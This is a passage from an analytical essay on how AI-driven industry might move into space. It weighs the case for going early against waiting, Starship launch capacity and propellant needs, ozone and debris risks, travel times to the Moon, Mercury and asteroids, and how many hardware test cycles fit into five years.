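Measured against known reserves, some elements would run short earlier. Binder's panels would exhaust reserves of iodine and caesium by around 100 terawatts, though seawater could supply more iodine. His figures imply that nickel reserves would last until about 540 terawatts and copper reserves until about 1,100, or five and six doublings. He expects copper to become a constraint only once panels cover most of the land. But according to his table, the panels would need 5,300 million tonnes of copper by then, while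 all known copper, including deposits too poor to mine today, comes to 1,500 million.

Shortages like these are unlikely to be enough on their own to move industry into space. Aluminium can replace much of the copper, and redesigning a panel would be easier than setting up a mine on an asteroid. But the shortages would slow growth on Earth, which would make growth in space more attractive.

### The case for waiting

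Machinery sent into space can no longer multiply on Earth. Suppose a planner sends 100 tonnes now, and it takes three years to start working and then doubles every year, as it would have on Earth. By year 20 it has grown to 13 million tonnes. If the planner instead keeps the 100 tonnes on Earth for eight years, it grows to 25,600 tonnes. If the planner then sends all of that, with the same three-year wait, it also grows to 13 million tonnes by year 20.

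If machines multiply equally fast on Earth and off it, the departure date makes no difference until growth on Earth slows. Off-world growth would probably be slower at first. If industry doubled every year on Earth but every two years off-world, waiting eight years would produce 16 times as much off-world industry by year 20 as leaving immediately. Waiting would also allow time for cheaper rockets and better machines, so an owner who cared only about growth would wait until growth on Earth slowed to the off-world rate.

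Others reach the same conclusion without calculations. *An informal review of space exploration* suggests that humanity could ignore space for 200 years and then expand far more easily using AI and self-copying robots. One commenter on *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics* thought it pretty unlikely that people would settle the solar system before growing a lot on Earth.

In *We Colonize The Sun First*, Hanson (2020) expects the off-Earth economy to stay small as long as firms still gain a great deal from being close to one another and energy and raw materials still take only a few per cent of income. He thinks robots will eventually leave because Earth will run short of energy and cooling, though at recent growth rates this would probably take several centuries.

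Automation would weaken his second reason. In Binder's calculations for an automated economy that runs on today's solar panels, electricity is the tightest constraint on growth. Someone trying to maximise growth might then start looking beyond Earth well before the land was full.

Going early would also delay growth on Earth only slightly. A space programme that took 1 per cent of all new investment would slow that growth by about 1 per cent, so 8.4 doublings, at one a year, would take one month longer. At today's level of investment, the programme would cost roughly $300 billion a year, about twelve times NASA's budget. The case for waiting therefore applies to moving much of the economy off-world, but even a fairly weak motive could justify a month's delay for a large pilot programme.

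### Reasons to go early

One attraction is that a panel in a suitable orbit faces the Sun almost all the time. It receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times as much as a sunny site on the ground. Today's solar power plants take about 19 months to generate as much energy as went into them and their supply chain. The same panels in orbit would take under three months, not counting the energy used to launch them, which would be large. If Binder's thin panels worked, energy would probably no longer be what limits growth on the ground. Sunlight alone is therefore unlikely to bring forward the start of large-scale space industry by much.

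An AI data centre needs mainly power, cooling and a data link, and it ships no heavy goods, so it would lose less than a steelworks by leaving Earth. Google is studying the idea in its Suncatcher project, and Elon Musk has talked of launching thousands of solar-powered AI satellites. If power for data centres ran short on the ground, companies might pay for many launches years before industry ran out of room to grow on Earth. Factories on Earth would make these satellites, so they would not count as off-world industry in the sense used here. But building and launching them would fund rockets and give companies experience in orbit that mining could use later, which could save a few years.

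Fear of rivals is harder to assess, because a head start may matter less than it seems. At one doubling a year, a country that began four years late would need a seed 16 times larger to catch up, but it could build one that large if its industry on Earth had grown at the same pace in the meantime. The head start becomes permanent if the first arrival can keep others out, for example by occupying the best sites. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that solar farms on the high seas or in space could establish a presence that rivals would find hard to challenge. Fear of being shut out could lead a government to start sooner even if nobody knew whether such claims would hold.

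In a comment on a forum post about competition for the Sun's energy, Davidson guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that one power could gain a decisive advantage without going to space, though he added that he might be wrong. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a small lead widens quickly. In the simplest model of this, a rival that starts 20 per cent smaller grows only fivefold while the leader grows 330-fold, which is about all the growth that solar power on land allows. The post's writer replied that growth on Earth would not obviously be decisive, because the first power into space might be able to shut others out, or reach resources first and defend them.

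Davidson's work also gives a reason to doubt his guess. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he finds that other countries might keep up by copying the leader's technology unless the leader made a large, coordinated effort to stop them. Several powers would then still be competing when the factories could equip a space programme, whereas a leader that had outgrown the rest would have nobody to race and could wait as long as it liked.

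Governments already fund space missions for prestige that make no sense as investments. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson complained that the US government spent more on space research than on its main health and science agencies combined, far out of proportion to the research's scientific value. This suggests that governments don't wait for a financial return before spending on space. Prestige is enough to motivate bases and small demonstration plants, which could shorten the later work of learning to mine in space. But it has never sustained anything on an industrial scale, and American space spending fell sharply after the Moon landings.

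Owners who care about the very long run also have little reason to hurry, unless they fear that rivals will take the Sun's energy first. Sunlight that nobody captures is lost forever, and in one year the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses in a year. But it will shine for roughly five billion more years, so a year's delay loses only one part in five billion of the total.

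On Binder's timetable, factories could equip a space programme in about year 4. A planner who cared only about growth would start large-scale work in space between year 9, when solar panels might cover a tenth of the land, and year 12, when they would cover all of it. Competition could bring the start forward by about five to eight years, or by only two or three if growth sped up to one doubling a month after the first two doublings. Fear of rivals is the motive most likely to remove the whole wait, though demand for computing in orbit could shorten it. If several powers were still competing, deciding to start would probably add little delay, perhaps a year or two at most. If one power had already won on Earth, or the main powers had agreed to hold off, the wait could last a decade or longer.

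## How much mass rockets could lift from Earth each year

Robot factories might build thousands of rockets, but the cargo those rockets could lift would also depend on propellant, launch pads and the atmosphere. In 2025, rockets carried only about 3,000 tonnes of payload to orbit. Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026), which draws on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's launch catalogue, gives 2,867 tonnes, while McDowell's own *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, gives 3,194 tonnes.

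SpaceX lifted 81 per cent of Kadoa's total on 165 flights of its Falcon 9 rocket, or about 14 tonnes a flight. According to Jalopnik's *SpaceX Was Over Half Of All Orbital Rocket Launches Worldwide In 2025* (2025), the company recovered 162 of the boosters, and one booster has flown 32 times. But Falcon 9 loses its upper stage on every flight. China came second, lifting about 340 tonnes in 92 launch attempts with 25 types of rocket, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026). Russia made 17 attempts and Europe eight.

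SpaceX carried 121 tonnes in 2019, and its yearly total has since doubled about every 17 months. If the world's total grew at that pace from 2025, it would reach a million tonnes a year in about 12 years (8.4 doublings), without help from transformative AI.

That extrapolation is generous. SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites made up 68 per cent of the mass launched in 2025. The rest grew from 568 tonnes in 2021 to 909 tonnes in 2025, a rate that doubles it only about every six years. Launch has grown quickly because SpaceX was both the carrier and the main customer. Growth also stalled in 2026. Kadoa counts 1,683 tonnes for SpaceX up to 14 November, a yearly pace about a sixth below 2025's, though the masses for about a third of those launches are still early estimates. *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026) reports 113 launches and 1,517 tonnes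 since the start of the year, based on SpaceX's third-quarter results.

### What Starship has done so far

SpaceX is relying on Starship for its next large increase in launch capacity. Starship has a booster with 33 engines, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage with six, called Ship. SpaceX plans to catch both at the launch tower and fly them again. It already reuses Falcon 9 boosters, but no company routinely reuses an upper stage, which has to survive re-entry from orbital speed.

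Two Starships in a row exploded in flight in 2025 and scattered wreckage over the Atlantic, according to WTOP News' *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026). SpaceX introduced a larger version, V3, on Flight 12 in May 2026. That flight carried mock satellites on a suborbital path, and SpaceX did not try to recover either stage. Flight 13 in July was also suborbital, and Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026) describes the booster's splashdown as on target but "hard".

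Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14, on 28 September. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, reports that one booster engine and one Ship engine shut down early. Controllers still released 26 working Starlink satellites, but cut the mission from ten hours to a little over three. Both stages came down in the sea as planned.

On Flight 15, launched on 13 November, SpaceX tried to bring both stages back to the tower. It caught only the Ship, which had circled Earth 14 times and released another 26 satellites in 22 and a half hours. IBTimes UK's *'Holy Grail of Spaceflight'* explains that a low-fuel alarm cut short the burn meant to return the booster to the launch site, so its software steered it out to sea, where it hovered before its safety system blew it up. SpaceX was still looking for the cause. As of 1 December, according to Tesla Mag's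 *Starship vol 16* (2026), neither SpaceX nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had given a date for Flight 16.

The company's targets are far ahead of this record.

| | Flown by 1 December 2026 | SpaceX's target |
|---|---|---|
| Payload per flight | 26 satellites, perhaps 50 tonnes | Up to 100 tonnes |
| Flights a year | 4 in 2026 | More than 10,000 by 2030 |
| Booster | 3 older boosters caught, 2 of them flown again, no V3 booster caught | Catch and reuse on every flight |
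| Ship | 1 caught, none flown again | Catch and reuse on every flight |

The 50 tonnes assumes about two tonnes per satellite. SpaceX intends V3 to carry 100 tons, according to The Space Review. The booster record comes from *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026), and the target of 10,000 flights comes from *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year* (Wall, 2026). After Flight 14, Musk wrote that Starship was two to three years away from flying every hour. The shortest gap between two flights in 2026 was 46 days.

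### What a million tonnes a year would take

Musk's target gives a useful ceiling to work through:

1,000,000 tonnes / 100 tonnes per flight = 10,000 flights a year, or about 27 a day

A rocket would launch every 53 minutes. A full Starship holds roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, and its engines burn about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen for each tonne of methane, so each flight needs about 1,100 tonnes of methane and 3,900 tonnes of oxygen. The table shows the yearly totals, assuming it takes about 0.5 kWh to extract and chill a kilogram of oxygen and 0.3 kWh to chill a kilogram of methane.

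| Needed each year for 10,000 flights | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | 11 million tonnes | 0.4 per cent of natural gas |
| Liquid oxygen | 39 million tonnes | |
| Electricity, with methane from gas wells | 23 terawatt-hours | Under 0.1 per cent |
| Electricity, with methane made from water and captured carbon dioxide | About 320 terawatt-hours | About 1 per cent |

The last row is high because each kilogram of methane needs half a kilogram of hydrogen, and splitting water to get it takes about 25 kilowatt-hours. This would also yield four kilograms of oxygen, slightly more than the rocket needs to burn the methane. Even then, average demand would be about 37 gigawatts, a small load for an economy that had doubled its electricity supply.

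Launch energy matters more when the cargo is a power source. Starship burns 11 kilograms of methane for each kilogram it lifts, which releases about 550 megajoules. Launch alone would therefore add about 64 days to the energy payback time of a solar panel that delivered 100 watts per kilogram in orbit.

Reaching 10,000 flights a year from the pads SpaceX has or plans would require a hard pace. Wall reports that the company has two at Starbase, its site in Texas, is preparing three in Florida and wants to start building 12 in Louisiana in 2027, at a cost of $100 billion. Each of these 17 pads would have to launch 1.6 times a day, every day. The company's request for up to 456 launches a year from Texas works out at a little under one launch per pad per working day. At that rate, 10,000 flights would need about 44 pads.

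The number of vehicles depends on how quickly each can fly again:

vehicles = flights per day × days between flights of the same vehicle

The shortest time between two flights of the same Falcon 9 booster is nine days. If Starship's boosters and Ships took that long, SpaceX would need about 250 of each to launch 28 times a day. If each flew once a day, it would need 28 of each. Boosters return within minutes, but a Ship must wait until Earth's rotation brings the launch site back under its orbit, which happens about twice a day at most sites. A launch site on the equator avoids this wait, because a Ship in an equatorial orbit passes over it every time it circles Earth.

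At the ceiling of a million tonnes a year to low Earth orbit, about 100,000 tonnes of cargo would reach the Moon annually. Getting from that orbit to the lunar surface takes about 6 kilometres per second of delta-v. With an exhaust speed of 3.7 kilometres per second in vacuum, the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 5. Landing 100 tonnes of cargo in a 100-tonne ship would therefore require 1,000 tonnes in orbit, mostly propellant, which would take ten flights to launch.

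### What robot factories would and would not speed up

An industrial explosion would remove most of these shortages. If each vehicle lasted 100 flights, replacing worn-out ones would take 100 new boosters and 100 new Ships a year, with 3,900 engines in total. Robots could also build the pads, gas plants and power lines.

With enough factories, a government might not need reusable rockets. Building 10,000 Starships a year and discarding each after one flight would use very little of the world's steel, but it would require 390,000 engines. Carmakers build about that many vehicles in two days, though a rocket engine is much harder to make. SpaceX's trouble with catching boosters might therefore delay SpaceX more than it would delay a large space programme.

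Reliability is harder to achieve. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX claims a success rate above 99 per cent for its Falcon rockets. If Starship succeeded 99 per cent of the time, 10,000 flights a year would still include about 100 failures, or about two a week. Engineers find rare faults mostly by flying, so more rockets would help. A programme with spare vehicles could fly tests every day and accept losses that would ruin a company today.

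Airspace could also limit flights, however many rockets factories could build. In a draft environmental assessment from July 2026, the FAA estimated that each Ship returning to Texas would close a corridor over the western United States for about half an hour. It expected 22 returns a year to affect about 6,600 airline flights, or 300 per return. At the same rate, 10,000 returns a year would affect 3 million flights and close the corridor for nearly 14 hours a day. Operators would have to move to remote coasts or floating platforms, with return paths over open sea. Such sites would take time to build, and launch licensing could add further delay.

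### Soot, water and metal in the upper atmosphere

More factories would not increase the amount of exhaust the atmosphere can safely take. Carbon dioxide is the smallest problem, since 10,000 flights a year would emit about 30 million tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of what airliners emit. Rocket exhaust does more harm per tonne than airliner exhaust because rockets release soot, water and other gases above the weather, where rain can't wash them out.

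Rocket soot absorbs sunlight and heats the thin air around it. In a 2022 modelling study, Maloney, Portmann and colleagues added 10,000 tonnes of it a year to a simulated atmosphere, about ten times what rockets emitted then. Parts of the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone, warmed by up to 1.5 °C, and the ozone layer thinned over the northern hemisphere. A Starship burns very roughly 1,800 tonnes of propellant between 15 and 65 kilometres up, so 10,000 flights a year would emit less soot than that only if soot made up less than about one part in 2,000 of the exhaust. Methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in Falcon 9, but there are few public measurements of soot from large methane engines in flight, and these may be the most useful data still missing.

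Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, used a model of climate and atmospheric chemistry to compare two scenarios for 2030 with a world without rockets. With 884 launches a year, the ozone layer was 0.17 per cent thinner outside the polar regions. With 2,040 launches, it was 0.29 per cent thinner there and 3.9 per cent thinner over Antarctica in spring. Multiplying these losses by five would not give a reliable estimate for 10,000 Starship flights, because much of the damage came from chlorine in solid-fuel boosters, which Starship doesn't have, and each Starship burns several times as much propellant as most rockets in use today.

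Water vapour emissions are more certain, since burning methane always produces water. Each flight would release about 2,500 tonnes, probably more than half of it in the stratosphere or higher. The closest study of such a fleet, Larson, Portmann and colleagues (2017), simulated a hydrogen-fuelled reusable launcher flying 100,000 times a year. In the simulation, water vapour rose by about 10 per cent in the stratosphere and doubled in the layer above it. High clouds near the poles increased, and the world lost about 0.5 per cent of its ozone, mostly because of nitrogen oxides that form when engines and returning vehicles heat the air. Starship is much larger than that launcher, so 10,000 flights could release a similar amount of water, within a factor of a few.

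Satellites and rocket stages that burn up on re-entry leave metal in the atmosphere. Murphy and colleagues (2023) flew instruments through the stratosphere and found aluminium and other spacecraft metals in about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles there. Ferreira, Huang and colleagues (2024) simulated, atom by atom, how a satellite's aluminium oxidises. They estimated that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminium oxide, which can speed up reactions that destroy ozone. They also estimated that re-entries left 17 tonnes of it in 2022, and that planned satellite networks could raise this to more than 360 tonnes a year. Maloney and colleagues (2025) modelled 10,000 tonnes a year, which they thought possible by 2040. In their simulations, this warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by up to about 1.5 °C and weakened the winds that circle the South Pole.

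Satellites that stay near Earth add this metal, but cargo sent to the Moon or an asteroid does not. Musk's planned AI satellites could number a million. If each weighed two tonnes and lasted five years, 400,000 tonnes would fall back every year. At Ferreira's ratio, that would leave 48,000 tonnes of aluminium oxide a year, nearly five times the amount in Maloney's model.

Throwing rockets away would be worse still for the atmosphere. Discarding ten thousand Ships a year would drop more than a million tonnes of steel into it, whereas meteors bring in perhaps 10,000 tonnes of material. Even if only a tenth of the steel turned to vapour, that would be ten times as much as meteors bring in. So protecting the atmosphere is a stronger reason to reuse Ships than saving the cost of building them, except for Ships that fly one way and become scrap metal for a lunar factory.

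On this evidence, lifting a million tonnes a year would cause real but probably bearable harm, with ozone losses of about one per cent if methane engines turn out to be clean. At ten million tonnes a year, the losses could approach the worst caused by chlorofluorocarbons, which governments banned as a result. None of the studies modelled a methane fleet of either size, so both judgements could be badly wrong. A government racing its rivals might accept the damage, but the ozone loss would harm other countries too.

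### Other ways off the planet

Reaching low orbit takes about 33 megajoules per kilogram in principle, while Starship burns 550, so a better method could save a lot of energy and exhaust. An electromagnetic track could launch cargo from a mountain. A track that accelerated cargo to 8 kilometres per second at 1,000 times gravity would be about 3.3 kilometres long, and the cargo would leave it in air thick enough to melt most shields. Metal ingots or tanks of water might survive, but delicate machines would not. Limiting the acceleration to 100 times gravity would be gentle enough for the machines, but the track would have to be ten times longer.

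A space elevator, a cable from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit, would avoid both the acceleration and the exhaust, but it needs a material far stronger for its weight than anything manufacturers can make in long lengths. Rockets with nuclear engines could carry more per tonne of propellant, but few governments would let thousands a year take off through the atmosphere. AI engineers might make one of these work within a decade or two, but a forecast should not assume that any will be ready to launch the first seed factories.

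### Whether debris could close the way out

More launches also mean more wreckage in orbit, and collisions there create fragments that cause further collisions. Engineers call a runaway chain of this sort Kessler syndrome. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse asks whether it could trap everyone on Earth. His estimate multiplies the rate of lethal impacts on a square metre of spacecraft by the rocket's area and its time in the crowded zone:

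expected collisions = 10^−11 per square metre per second × 100 square metres × 500 seconds = 5 × 10^−7

That is one lost rocket in two million launches. Satellites face a much greater risk because they stay in the zone for years, while a departing rocket crosses it in about eight minutes.

He considers Kessler syndrome more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if operators keep breaking disposal rules and nobody gets better at avoiding or removing debris. Even then, under pessimistic assumptions that raise the danger 500,000-fold, each launch would have 0.25 collisions on average. About 78 per cent of launches would get through, so a programme would need 28 per cent more of them. He concludes that an accidental build-up would probably not make space inaccessible, though he calls the note rough. He does expect around a million tonnes of debris in the most harmful mix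 of sizes to stop unshielded rockets.

Moorhouse's result is less reassuring for a real programme. He allows for growth by a factor of 50, but a million tonnes a year is about 330 times today's traffic, so his margin would depend on most of that mass leaving Earth's orbit. Ships bound for the Moon would also have to wait in orbit for tankers. A week's wait is 1,200 times longer than a straight climb, and in Moorhouse's bad case an unshielded ship would be hit about 300 times before it left. Severe debris could therefore stop refuelling in crowded orbits even while launches continued. Operators might refuel in very low orbits, where air drag clears fragments quickly, or send smaller ships that need no refuelling.

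Moorhouse is somewhat more worried about a state that deliberately filled orbit with debris to keep others on Earth. That could give the state a lasting advantage if it had already built a self-sustaining presence beyond Earth. He thinks shielding could make such a blockade very hard, and that other states would probably notice the preparations. He thinks damage to satellites is the larger danger.

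### How long the build-up would take

Launch capacity would depend on how far Starship had developed by the time transformative AI arrived. Bergin (2026), in *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A*, reports that the current approval path leads to 146 launches a year across three sites. With full loads of 100 tonnes, that would be 14,600 tonnes a year, about five times what the world launched in 2025. Sending a 100-tonne seed factory to the Moon would take less than a month of that capacity, so launch would add almost no delay before first extraction, provided that refuelling in orbit worked.

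Going from 146 flights to 10,000 takes about six doublings. American military aircraft production doubled yearly from 1940 to 1944, and at that pace the build-up would take six years. It would take three years if the number of rockets grew as fast as the number of humanoid robots does now. Much of the build-up could overlap with the three to seven years of factory-building on Earth.

The limit on launch mass would matter most to an off-world industry with low closure. At 50 per cent closure, 100,000 tonnes of parts landed on the Moon each year would support only 200,000 tonnes of new plant.

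## Travel times, launch windows and signal delay

After cargo reaches low Earth orbit, the length of the trip depends mostly on how its destination and Earth move around the Sun. Spacecraft coast nearly all the way, because the propellant to keep ordinary engines running would leave no room for cargo. In 1925 the German engineer Walter Hohmann published the path that usually needs the least propellant between two circular orbits. It is half an ellipse, touching Earth's orbit at one end and the destination's at the other. The ship fires its engine once to enter the ellipse and again to match the destination's speed. The trip takes half the time of a full orbit:

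trip time in years = 0.5 × ((r1 + r2) / 2)^1.5

Here r1 and r2 are the distances of the two bodies from the Sun, with Earth's distance counted as 1. Mercury's is 0.387, which gives a travel time of 0.289 years, or 105 days.

Mercury has to be at the meeting point when the ship arrives, so the ship can leave only when the two planets are at the right angle to each other. This happens once in each synodic period, the time the faster planet takes to gain a full lap on the slower one:

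1 / synodic period = 1 / faster body's year − 1 / slower body's year

Mercury orbits the Sun every 88 days and Earth every 365, so a launch window between them opens roughly every 116 days (1/88 − 1/365 ≈ 1/116). Mercury's orbit is elliptical and tilted relative to Earth's, so some windows require much more propellant than others.

Launch windows are furthest apart for bodies whose orbital periods are close to Earth's, because they take the longest to line up with Earth again. An asteroid that circles the Sun in 390 days does so only about every 16 years. According to *Few Asteroids Look Ripe for Astronaut Visit By 2025*, one asteroid that NASA considered for a crewed visit offered a 170-day round trip in March 2020, with the next chance in 2036.

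| Destination | Delta-v from low Earth orbit (km/s) | Cheapest one-way trip | Time between windows | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 6.0 | 3 to 5 days | Days to a month | 1.3 seconds |
| Near-Earth asteroids | Typically 6.7, under 4.5 for the easiest | 2 to 7 months | Often years for any one asteroid | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| Mars | 6.3 | 8.5 months | 26 months | 3 to 22 minutes |
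| Main asteroid belt | 9.6 | 15 months | 15 months | 14 to 31 minutes |
| Mercury | 16 | 3.5 months | 116 days | 5 to 12 minutes |

The delta-v figures for the Moon and Mars come from *Spectral properties of near-Earth and Mars-crossing asteroids using Sloan photometry* (2016). The Mars figure would be lower if a spacecraft used the planet's atmosphere for much of its braking. The figures for near-Earth asteroids come from *Ultra-Low Delta-v Objects and the Human Exploration of Asteroids* (2011), in which only 65 of the 6,699 objects then known needed less than 4.5 kilometres per second. The main belt figures assume an asteroid 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The figures for the Moon and Mercury include landing.

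For a mine that ships its ore home, the return trip matters more than the outward one because, as *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?* (2013) points out, the ore would weigh far more than the equipment. A factory that used the ore on the spot to build more of itself would not have to ship it home.

### Why missions to Mercury took years

The equations in *Asteroid mining with small spacecraft and its economic feasibility* (2018) give the change in speed at each end of the ellipse:

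first change = v1 × |√(2 × r2 / (r1 + r2)) − 1|

second change = v2 × |1 − √(2 × r1 / (r1 + r2))|

Here v1 and v2 are the speeds at which the two bodies circle the Sun, 29.8 kilometres per second for Earth and 47.9 for Mercury. The results are 7.5 kilometres per second at Earth and 9.6 at Mercury. A burn close to a planet adds more energy to the ship, so leaving from low Earth orbit takes only 5.5. But Mercury's gravity speeds up the arriving ship and the planet has no air to slow it, so landing takes about 10.5. The total is 16 kilometres per second.

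With the same engines as in the earlier lunar example, the starting mass would have to be about 76 times the mass that lands. The same ship and cargo would require about 15,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, or 150 Starship flights instead of ten, not counting the extra tanks.

NASA's MESSENGER probe saved propellant by taking a six-and-a-half-year route to Mercury. In Harwood (2004), *The long and winding road*, the mission manager, Robert Farquhar, says that a direct flight would have taken three and a half months, but propellant would have made up 85 per cent of the spacecraft instead of 55 per cent, and the launch would have needed a much larger rocket. MESSENGER flew past Earth once, Venus twice and Mercury three times, using the planets' gravity to bring its path closer to Mercury's. *Mission Design*, by Johns Hopkins APL, which ran the mission, gives the final braking burn as 0.86 kilometres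 per second. A probe arriving directly from Earth would have needed about 6.6 kilometres per second to enter the same orbit.

A chain of flybys can also turn a short launch delay into a long arrival delay. MESSENGER's launch slipped from March to August 2004, and Harwood reports that its arrival slipped from April 2009 to March 2011.

BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission, took eight years to reach Mercury. It launched in October 2018 and made nine flybys, using solar-powered ion engines between them that push gently for months. Partial faults in the propulsion system delayed its arrival by almost eleven months, according to Infobae's *Una sonda espacial logró entrar en la órbita de Mercurio* (2026). It entered orbit on 21 November 2026. Its scientific work is due to start in April 2027, according to the European Space Agency's *Latest updates* (2026).

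These missions were slow because propellant in orbit was expensive. At 10,000 Starship flights a year, the 150 flights needed for a direct trip to Mercury would take five or six days to launch. At 146 flights a year, they would take about a year, longer than the trip itself.

### Faster ships

Burning more propellant can shorten a trip to Mars from eight and a half months to around six, but the ship still has to wait for a launch window. Only a much larger delta-v would let it leave at almost any time.

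Electric engines use far less propellant because their exhaust is about ten times faster, but their thrust is weak. Their acceleration depends on how much power the ship has for each kilogram of its total mass:

acceleration = 2 × efficiency × power per kilogram / exhaust speed

A ship with 10 watts of electrical power per kilogram, engines that are 60 per cent efficient and an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second would gain about 35 metres per second each day. Spiralling in from Earth's orbit to Mercury's requires a velocity change of about 18 kilometres per second, so the engines would run for some 17 months. Propellant would make up less than half of the ship's mass at departure. Doubling the power per kilogram would halve the time, and solar panels would produce more power as the ship neared the Sun. Better power supplies could make Mercury much easier to reach without years of flybys.

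Solar sails need no propellant because sunlight pushes them. MESSENGER's controllers used this pressure on its sunshade and panels to make small corrections to its path. Japan's IKAROS, launched in 2010, had a sail of about 200 square metres. To carry 100 tonnes with a useful acceleration, at a total mass of 10 grams per square metre, a sail would have to cover ten square kilometres. Sails this large might eventually carry bulk cargo, but planning the first shipments around them would be unwise.

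### Running machines from a distance

People on Earth can operate machines on the Moon, but slowly. A command and its reply take about 2.5 seconds at the speed of light, and about three seconds is typical in practice, according to *Exploratory study on time-delayed excavator teleoperation in virtual lunar construction simulation* (Seo, Gupta and Ham, 2024). In that study, people picked up rocks with a simulated lunar excavator, and the delay made them significantly worse at the task. Operators who face such a delay tend to make one small movement, wait to see what happened, and then make the next.

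*Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) found, in an experiment with a real rover on Earth, that exploring a site took 150 per cent longer with a video delay of 2.6 seconds than with one of 0.4 seconds or less. In NASA's simulations of a lunar rover, described by Litaker, Beaton and colleagues (2025) in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, operators finished every route even with an eight-second delay, though they drove more slowly, braked more often and found the work harder. They had between half an hour and three hours of practice, and thought full proficiency would take a year.

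According to Jalopnik's *The Next Lunar Rover Might Be Driven From 238,900 Miles Away*, the company Lunar Outpost intends to drive its rover from Colorado at 15 miles per hour, about 24 kilometres per hour. At the longer delays, NASA's operators often cruised at 1 to 1.5.

Remote control from Earth soon becomes impractical beyond the Moon. If a repair takes 1,000 commands and the operator waits for a reply to each, the waiting totals 50 minutes on the Moon, about 12 days on Mercury and a month in the main asteroid belt. Contact also fails for days or longer when the Sun lies between Earth and the machine.

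Capable AI would remove most of the signal delay problem because it could run on computers at the site. Seo and colleagues treat remote control as a stopgap until machines can work alone, and AI that could do an engineer's thinking would make remote control unnecessary for most jobs. The computers would need power, cooling and radiation shielding, but these needs are small compared with a refinery's. Signal delay would still slow important decisions if the owners wanted people on Earth to approve them. Operations on Mercury would also still have to wait for any spare parts that only a factory on Earth could make.

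### How many attempts fit into five years

New machines rarely work the first time in an unfamiliar place, and distance limits how often engineers can send an improved one. Suppose each test takes 30 days, AI engineers and robot factories need 60 days to build an improved machine, launches are always available, and the first ship leaves on day one.

| Destination | One-way trip | Days between launches | Tests finished in five years |
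|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 5 days | 95 | 19 |
| Mercury, direct | 105 days | 232 | 8 |
| Near-Earth asteroids, a new one each time | 180 days | 270 | 6 |
| One near-Earth asteroid with a window every 16 years | 180 days | About 5,800 | 1 |
| Mercury by MESSENGER's route | 6.6 years | | 0 |

At Mercury, the improved machine is ready on day 195, after the window on day 116, so it has to wait for the one on day 232.

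Moving to a new asteroid each time avoids the long wait. *Prospects for Future Human Space Flight Missions to Near-Earth Asteroids* (Barbee, Abell and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,658 that are easier or quicker to visit than Mars. *Mission Opportunities for Human Exploration of Nearby Planetary Bodies* (Foster and Daniels, 2016) describes crewed missions lasting 90 days to a year. But asteroids differ, so a drill that worked on one might fail on the next. Barbee and colleagues also note that astronomers have usually found the asteroids that are easiest to visit only when they were already close to Earth and their launch windows were about to open. NASA's planned NEO Surveyor telescope should find them earlier.

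The Moon's advantage over Mercury grows as engineers work faster. If they needed two years to build each new version, they could finish three tests on the Moon and two on Mercury. If they needed six months, they could finish nine on the Moon and five on Mercury. Travel time hardly matters at today's pace of engineering, but it would become one of the main limits once AI had made design and manufacturing fast.

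### Simulation, and sending many designs at once

Planners could send many designs on one ship instead of testing them one after another. If each design has a chance p of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n designs works is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten designs each have an independent 20 per cent chance of working, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one works. Testing them one after another on the Moon would take about two and a half years, whereas sending all ten to Mercury in one shipment could allow them to be tested in four and a half months. Cheap launch and robot factories would make it affordable to send all ten at once.

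However, designs often fail for the same reason. If there were an even chance that all ten relied on a wrong belief about Mercury's soil, the 89 per cent would fall to about 45. Some faults also stay hidden until engineers have fixed an earlier one. For example, they can't test a furnace on local ore while the digger that feeds it keeps jamming. Testing the furnace separately, with material brought from Earth, would help only as far as that material matched the real ore. Wear is even harder to test quickly. If a bearing fails after a year of exposure to dust, running more copies doesn't shorten that year.

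Launching at every Mercury window, without waiting for results, would allow 15 shipments in five years instead of eight. But each shipment's design could use results only from the shipment two windows earlier, so the longest chain of improvements would still be eight shipments long.

Simulation could catch many faults before launch, especially with AI doing the modelling, but BepiColombo gives some evidence of its limits. Its controllers rehearsed the arrival for five months and deliberately introduced faults, yet a software glitch ended the actual burn early. The rehearsals mainly trained people to respond, so they are weak evidence about what a thorough simulation of the software would have caught. The mission survived because its plan left room for error. The spacecraft entered a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one, and ESA expects to need no extra burns. Mining equipment with generous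 margins would be heavier, but it could keep working through faults that no simulation had predicted.

The most promising way to save cycles is to make changes on site. A seed factory with machine tools, spare motors and an AI engineer could reshape a digger's teeth in a day. This would work well for simple metal parts, but replacement chips, seals and precision bearings would still have to come from Earth for a long time, and some faults would always involve them.

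Nobody knows how many rounds of hardware from Earth a working mine would need. Ten rounds would take about two and a half years on the Moon, six on Mercury and seven on a series of near-Earth asteroids. If local repairs and better testing cut the number to four, the work would take under one year on the Moon, about two on Mercury and about three on the asteroids.

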